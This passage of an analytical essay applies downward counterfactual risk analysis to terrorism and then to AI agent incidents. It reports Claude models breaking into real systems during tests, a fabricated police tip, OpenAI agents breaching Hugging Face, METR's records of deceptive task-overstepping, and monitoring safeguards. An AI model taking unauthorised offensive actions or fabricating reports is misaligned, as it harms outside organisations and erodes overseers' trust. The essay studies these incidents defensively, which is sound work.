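| 8 | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% |

Each plotter has a 26% chance of exposing the plot. If these chances are independent, the probability that a plot with n members stays hidden is 0.74^n.

Real plotters' chances of exposure are unlikely to be independent, because plotters share habits, training and acquaintances. Suppose half of all groups are careful, with a 10% chance of exposure per member, and half are careless, with a 42% chance. The average is still 26%, but a ten-person plot would now escape detection about 18% of the time, compared with 5% in Woo's table, because the careful groups' risk grows more slowly with size. This error matters to insurers because elaborate plots can cause the largest losses. The table could also overstate large plots' chances of escape, since their members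 have to communicate more, which might make each of them easier to find.

Woo applies the same reasoning to the 2006 plot to blow up as many as seven transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives, which British police stopped. He estimates that the plot had about an 8% chance of success, given the number of plotters and the possibility of technical failure. He gives no breakdown, but the figure would fit a group of eight with a 9% chance of avoiding detection and a roughly 90% chance that the bombs worked. He also does not say whether success means destroying one plane or all seven, which would greatly affect the loss.

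He considers 8% high enough to justify the airport restrictions on liquids that followed. To turn that probability into an annual risk, an insurer would need to know how often people attempt such plots. If there were one plot every five years, for instance, the expected rate of successful attacks would be 0.2 × 0.08, or 0.016 a year.

### From EgyptAir 990 to 9/11

Woo's best-known terrorism example has no probabilities attached. He uses it to challenge the writer Nassim Taleb, who popularised the term "Black Swan" and argued that 9/11 would not have happened if people had reasonably conceived of the risk the day before. Woo replies that they could have found it in four steps:

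1. On 31 October 1999 a pilot deliberately crashed EgyptAir flight 990 into the Atlantic after it left New York for Cairo, killing everyone on board.
2. It would have been worse if the plane had come down near the coast and also killed people in boats.
3. It would have been worse still if it had crashed in Queens just after take-off and killed people on the ground.
4. The pilot could have turned back and flown into a Manhattan skyscraper.

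The fourth step is a bigger change than the others, because the pilot now wants to destroy a building as well as the plane. Woo supports it with the hijacking of an Air France plane in December 1994 by Algerian terrorists who intended to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. French commandos stormed the plane after an informant revealed the plan. That case is a better starting point than the EgyptAir crash, because the hijackers had already chosen a landmark as their target. Neither case leads directly to four simultaneous hijackings, but imagining one plane hitting one skyscraper would have been enough to prompt an insurer to study the impact and the fire.

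Woo goes further, claiming that Osama bin Laden himself conceived of 9/11 when he heard about the EgyptAir crash. The story comes from bin Laden's former aide Nasir al Wuhayshi, whose account appeared in an Al Qaeda newsletter in 2016. Wuhayshi said bin Laden wondered why the pilot had not flown the plane into buildings.

The dates don't support this as the origin of the attack. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Al Qaeda Aims at the American Homeland*, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the attack's main planner, proposed crashing planes into American buildings when he met bin Laden in mid-1996. Bin Laden approved the idea in late 1998 or early 1999 and told Mohammed in March or April 1999 that Al Qaeda would support it. That spring they drew up a target list that included the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. The EgyptAir crash happened about six months later.

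The Commission warns that its chronology relies heavily on the interrogation of captured Al Qaeda members, whom its staff could not question directly. But Wuhayshi's story also comes from an Al Qaeda member. Bin Laden may well have had the thought that Wuhayshi describes, but planning had begun before the crash, as Joscelyn (2016) points out in *AQAP Publishes Insider’s Account Of 9-11 Plot*, the article that the Lloyd's report cites for the story.

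The Commission's account is still good evidence against Taleb's claim, because people had conceived of such an attack years earlier. It also offers a better example of learning from events that could have been worse. Mohammed said he learned from the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center that explosives were unreliable and that he needed a new kind of attack. He and his nephew Ramzi Yousef, who carried out that bombing, began thinking about planes as weapons while working on a plot to blow up 12 airliners over the Pacific, which police in the Philippines foiled. An analyst studying the bombing and the foiled plot would have been studying the events from which 9/11 developed.

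### When the probabilities mislead

One statistical objection is that simulating different versions of an event does not add events to the historical record. If a modeller simulates 1,000 possible tracks for Hurricane Ivan and 250 of them hit New Orleans, the record still contains only one hurricane. Counting each track as a separate storm would make the record look far more informative than it is.

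The remedy is to give all versions of an event a combined weight of one. The basis for this is in Woo's 2017 paper, where the analyst lists the possible losses from each past event and their probabilities. If the probabilities add up to one, Hurricane Ivan counts as a quarter of a hit on New Orleans, however many tracks the modeller simulates. This gives a better idea of how severe hurricanes can be, but the number of hurricanes in the catalogue still limits what anyone can learn about their frequency.

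Simulating the weather from scratch comes closer to producing new data. Woo cites a 2017 study by Thompson and colleagues, who used a climate model to produce many versions of the weather between 1981 and 2015. They found a 7% chance that, in any given winter, at least one month would break the existing rainfall record in southeast England. The simulated winters vary more than slightly altered versions of one storm, but any fault in the climate model would affect all of them.

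Human judgement creates another problem. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) used correlational studies and experiments to examine how professional observers of world politics think about history. They found that the more effort experts put into exploring alternative pasts, the more they risked assigning too much probability to too many scenarios. Adding details to a scenario cannot make it more likely. If each of four steps has a 50% chance, the chance of all four is about 6%, but people who have worked through the scenario in detail may judge it much more likely.

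The same research also supports Woo's case for the search. Experts with strong theories about why history turned out as it did tended to deny that it could easily have gone differently. When researchers encouraged them to imagine particular alternatives, many surprised themselves. So working through scenarios in detail may help people discover dangers while making them worse at judging how likely those dangers are.

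Analysts can reduce this problem by checking that their probabilities are consistent. If a group gives a 10% chance to each of 12 mutually exclusive endings, the chances add up to 120%, so some of the estimates must be too high. Analysts can also ask people who didn't build the scenario to estimate its probability, and use forecasts or measured frequencies where they exist.

Looking only at worse outcomes also biases an estimate upwards. Suppose a storm caused $100 million of damage but could just as easily have caused $50 million or $150 million. The average of the three is $100 million, but leaving out the $50 million outcome raises it to $125 million. A fair calculation would count Ivan as a partial hit on New Orleans and Katrina as less than a full one, since Katrina could have missed.

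The precursor formula avoids this bias if analysts include every harmless episode and estimate the probabilities fairly. A collection of striking near-misses has the bias because people chose the events for how bad they could have been. Insurers can still use such a collection for reverse stress tests, but not to set prices.

Modellers also have to avoid counting the same danger twice. A good hurricane model already contains storms that hit Miami, so adding a version of Irma that does the same would overstate the risk. In that case, Woo and his co-authors recommend using the counterfactual to benchmark the model's results. An insurer would add it as a new event only if the model had nothing like it.

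## Applying the method to AI incidents

In 2020 three researchers proposed using downward counterfactuals to study the misuse and failure of AI systems. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, addressed AI observatories, which are bodies that track the technology's effects. They wanted these bodies to record what had gone wrong and then ask how it could have gone worse. They took the name retrospective counterfactual risk analysis (RCRA) from Woo, but in the journal version, *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2021), they call their method only "loosely inspired" by his. They designed their own procedure for sorting through a large number of incidents:

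1. Classify each incident by cause (malice or mistake) and by whether the danger arose before or after the system's deployment.
2. Group similar incidents within each class into clusters.
3. Go through the incidents one by one, within a time limit, and try to think of a plausible version that reaches a chosen level of harm. Drop the incident if nobody can.
4. Put the remaining incidents back into their clusters.

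They rated harm from 1 (almost none) to 5 (a threat to humanity's existence) and set the threshold at 4, which means lethal. They stress that the scale is only an illustration. Of the 15 clusters they started with, eight survived:

| Class | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Malice, before deployment | Harassment and extortion; disinformation; voyeurism; research on malicious AI; confusion over what is real and what is fake | Fraud by impersonation; espionage |
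| Malice, after deployment | Research on weaknesses in AI systems | None |
| Mistake, before deployment | Social pressure spread by social media | Biased classification; poor performance; policing tools that invade privacy; pseudo-science; persuasive targeting |
| Mistake, after deployment | Use in unforeseen conditions | None |

The result depends heavily on the analysts' imagination, as the dropped clusters show. One of them, "biased classification", included inaccurate medical diagnoses and faces that software had matched to the wrong person. The analysts dropped it even though a missed diagnosis can kill a patient and a false match could send armed police after an innocent person.

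Aliman and colleagues kept both research clusters by changing people's motives. The real security researchers looked for weaknesses to warn others, but in the worse version they are malicious and use what they find to cause harm, such as fatal road accidents. Changing motives this way is a much bigger change than having a storm surge arrive at high tide.

Woo searches for worse outcomes in small steps, whereas Aliman and colleagues go straight to a lethal version of the incident and need only one such version. Their method is faster when there are many incidents to sort, but it leaves critics no chain of small changes to check. It also gives a scenario with one death the same rating as one with thousands.

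The researchers write up each surviving cluster as a short story about the past. For malicious uses, the story covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For accidents, it covers what the designers wanted, what they didn't know and what happened as a result. The researchers then ask what could have kept the harm below the lethal threshold. For harassment with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI), they suggest software that detects the pattern on social media and alerts a person, who can ask social services to contact the victim.

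Woo claims that his search can find Black Swans, but Aliman and colleagues say theirs cannot predict the future. They cite the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that a society cannot know in advance what it will later discover. Attackers will invent new methods, and developers will make mistakes that nobody has yet thought of. Aliman and colleagues compare their method to penetration testing, in which security experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The system may still be vulnerable if the experts find nothing, and attackers may never exploit the weaknesses they do find.

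### The 2020 scenarios and what followed

One scenario involved sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of a victim. Aliman and colleagues wrote that scammers could already do this with deepfakes, that this had not yet happened, and that it could lead to suicides. In February 2025 a 16-year-old boy in Kentucky died by suicide after someone threatened to circulate an AI-generated nude image of him unless he paid, according to his family.

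The scenario was right, but it went only slightly beyond what people already knew. The paper cites warnings to teenagers about deepfake sextortion, research linking ordinary sextortion to suicide, and reports that victims of deepfake pornography had considered killing themselves. The coronavirus scenario in the Lloyd's report was a similar success.

The paper was less helpful about the incidents of 2026, many of which involved AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves on computers and websites. None of its eight scenarios involves an AI system breaking into a computer or filing a false report while carrying out a task. The closest cluster is "use in unforeseen conditions", but its scenario is about medical AI giving unreliable advice during a pandemic worse than Covid-19. The 2020 record contained no comparable agents, so the search had no incidents of this kind to start from.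 Woo's searches have the same limit, but an earthquake record stays relevant for centuries, while the AI record was missing an important type of incident within six years.

### What incident records contain

A downward search needs records of events that did little harm, but not all AI incident records include them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts events that nearly caused harm. The OECD distinguishes an AI "incident", which caused harm, from an AI "hazard", which plausibly could have. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents". It defines these by consequences such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a false message that nobody read would probably not count.

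The most useful record for this purpose may be *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. It was compiled by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR grades the incidents by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, not by how much damage the agent did. It also marks those that came closest to what an agent would need to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning a copy of itself running outside human control. This is close to Woo's question about near-misses. In 25 of the incidents the agent both overstepped its task and was deceptive, but it never effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

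The total of 44 is a poor guide to how common such behaviour is. METR took 18 incidents from its own tests, choosing the most interesting after a quick review of a larger number. It had judged more than 100 solutions in those tests to be cheating. Another 24 incidents came from public documents, and 21 of these were in reports that Anthropic had published about its own models. This may be because Anthropic's models misbehave more than others or because Anthropic discloses more. The list also leaves out how many tasks ended without trouble, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. METR warns that companies may have missed much worse incidents or kept them private.

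Even a developer with access to all its own logs has trouble counting incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought the models could have gone online, and found three incidents. The search missed some tests with internet access, including one with a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

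Dividing the four incidents by the 481 million transcripts would not give a meaningful rate either, because the first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look. An incident can also involve more than one test run. In one of the four, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

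### Working through the false police tip

A false tip that another Claude model sent to Philadelphia police can illustrate the method. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was having Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026), although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty. Its instructions forbade entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

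The police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say the company told them on 7 October, while Anthropic says it was 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The incident would have been worse if a detective had read the tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the notification email went to spam. Spam filters make mistakes, so the email could easily have reached an inbox. A detective might then have wasted a few hours on it, but the harm would probably still have been small because the tip named nobody and gave the police no way to contact its sender.

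The incident could have been worse if the model had sent more false tips. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same website in four runs, which shows that a model can repeat a harmful action. If each tip had a 10% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of ten would do so is 65% (1 − 0.9^10). The 10% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the filter treats each tip independently, which is unlikely if the tips are worded alike. Because Anthropic's test chose pages at random, the model would also be more likely to send single messages to many organisations than many tips to one police department.

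Because the selection was random, the model could also have landed on a different form. Fortune mentions a separate case in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first. A false message would do more harm on a site for reporting child abuse, where officials may have to act quickly on anonymous reports, or on a police page that described a suspect or named a wanted person. Claude used the street name from the Philadelphia page, so it might well have used a person's name from such a page.

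The delay could plausibly have been much longer than 72 days, because the incident that Anthropic missed in its first search took about seven months to come to light. With a delay that long, the police would have learned about the July tip in February 2027.

A long delay does little harm while a message sits in a spam folder, but if the message names someone and a detective reads it, that person could be under suspicion for months before anyone learns that a machine made up the evidence. Each of these changes has some support, but the combination is less likely than any one of them.

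Anthropic said that Claude seemed to be producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. This matters for how the company should train its models, but it doesn't make the worse versions of the incident less plausible, because all of them could happen without the model intending any harm. The model would only have to treat a real form as an exercise.

### The same conduct by a stronger model

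Analysts can also vary the model's capability. Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and its tip was vague. A more capable model could have looked up news reports about the murder and written a tip that agreed with them, which a detective would have found harder to dismiss.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or training. If so, a natural way to imagine a worse version of an incident is to suppose that a more capable model had behaved the same way.

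A stronger model might also have understood that the murder was real and left the form alone, so greater capability could make an incident less likely but more harmful. However, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when tested on the record of one of the break-ins, which Anthropic had altered to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model did so even though it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely.

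Capability also differs from the factors Woo changes. An earthquake that struck on a Saturday could have struck on a Monday, but there is no reason to expect the next one will. AI companies are making their models more capable, so a scenario with a stronger model is partly a forecast.

Analysts can also find changes to try in developers' own reassurances. Anthropic says that in each of the four break-ins, a single copy of Claude worked alone, stuck to its assigned exercise and never tried to hide its actions. An analyst can reverse each point and ask what would have happened if several copies had cooperated, if the model had gone beyond the exercise, or if it had hidden its actions.

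In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called this a "warning shot", which treats the incident as a disaster that almost happened. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers the police tip and similar cases, emphasises their "minimal real-world impact". That describes the actual outcome, which in Philadelphia depended partly on a spam filter. Anthropic still took the cases seriously enough to turn off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

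### Judging what is plausible

Hydrologists can calculate what a storm would have done elsewhere, but there is no comparable model of how a detective responds to an anonymous tip. Analysts can ask detectives or look at how police handled earlier false tips, but the answer will still involve a lot of judgement.

The AI's part in an incident is easier to study than an event like the Nepal earthquake, because researchers can run the same model again under changed conditions, as Anthropic did with the altered record. They could copy the Philadelphia page onto a closed network, run Claude Haiku 4.5 on it 1,000 times and count how often it submits a tip. They could then add a suspect's name to the page and count how often the model repeats it. If the model never repeated the name in 1,000 independent runs, they could be 95% confident that it would do so less than about 0.3% of the time on that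 page.

A model may behave differently in such tests if it recognises that the page is a copy, and outsiders may not have the original instructions or access to the same version of the model. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Claude Mythos 5 incident so that others can study it. However, in its October report it left out the organisations' names and some details of each case, at the organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

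AI systems and the rules around them also change quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that monitors for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This might not have stopped the police tip, because the model was supposed to be online. But Anthropic says other new tools blocked all the cases in its October report when it tested the tools on them.

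A repeat of the July incident in Anthropic's own tests was therefore much less plausible by mid-October. Analysts need to revise their scenarios when safeguards change and ask where the new safeguards don't apply. Anthropic sells Claude Haiku 4.5 to businesses, and turning off internet access in its own tests does not limit what its customers' agents can reach.

Incidents that nobody reports are harder to do anything about. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their own records but didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found the January break-in while preparing transcripts to share with METR, and might never have found it without that outside review. Companies that search their logs less carefully will have fewer incidents to disclose and may look safer. Bot Mutiny notes that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, responded to Anthropic's October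 report by calling for independent verification.

A company can act on a worse version of an incident without knowing how probable it is, much as an insurer can use a reverse stress test. The Philadelphia example suggests that developers should forbid models to submit forms during tests, use copies of websites where possible, and warn the recipient as soon as they find a false message. These measures take little effort and would be worth taking even if most of the worse versions turned out to be very unlikely. Delaying a new model for months is far more disruptive, so that decision depends on how often serious incidents would otherwise happen. The precursor formula could help estimate this, but it needs a reliable count of the harmless cases, which current records don't provide.
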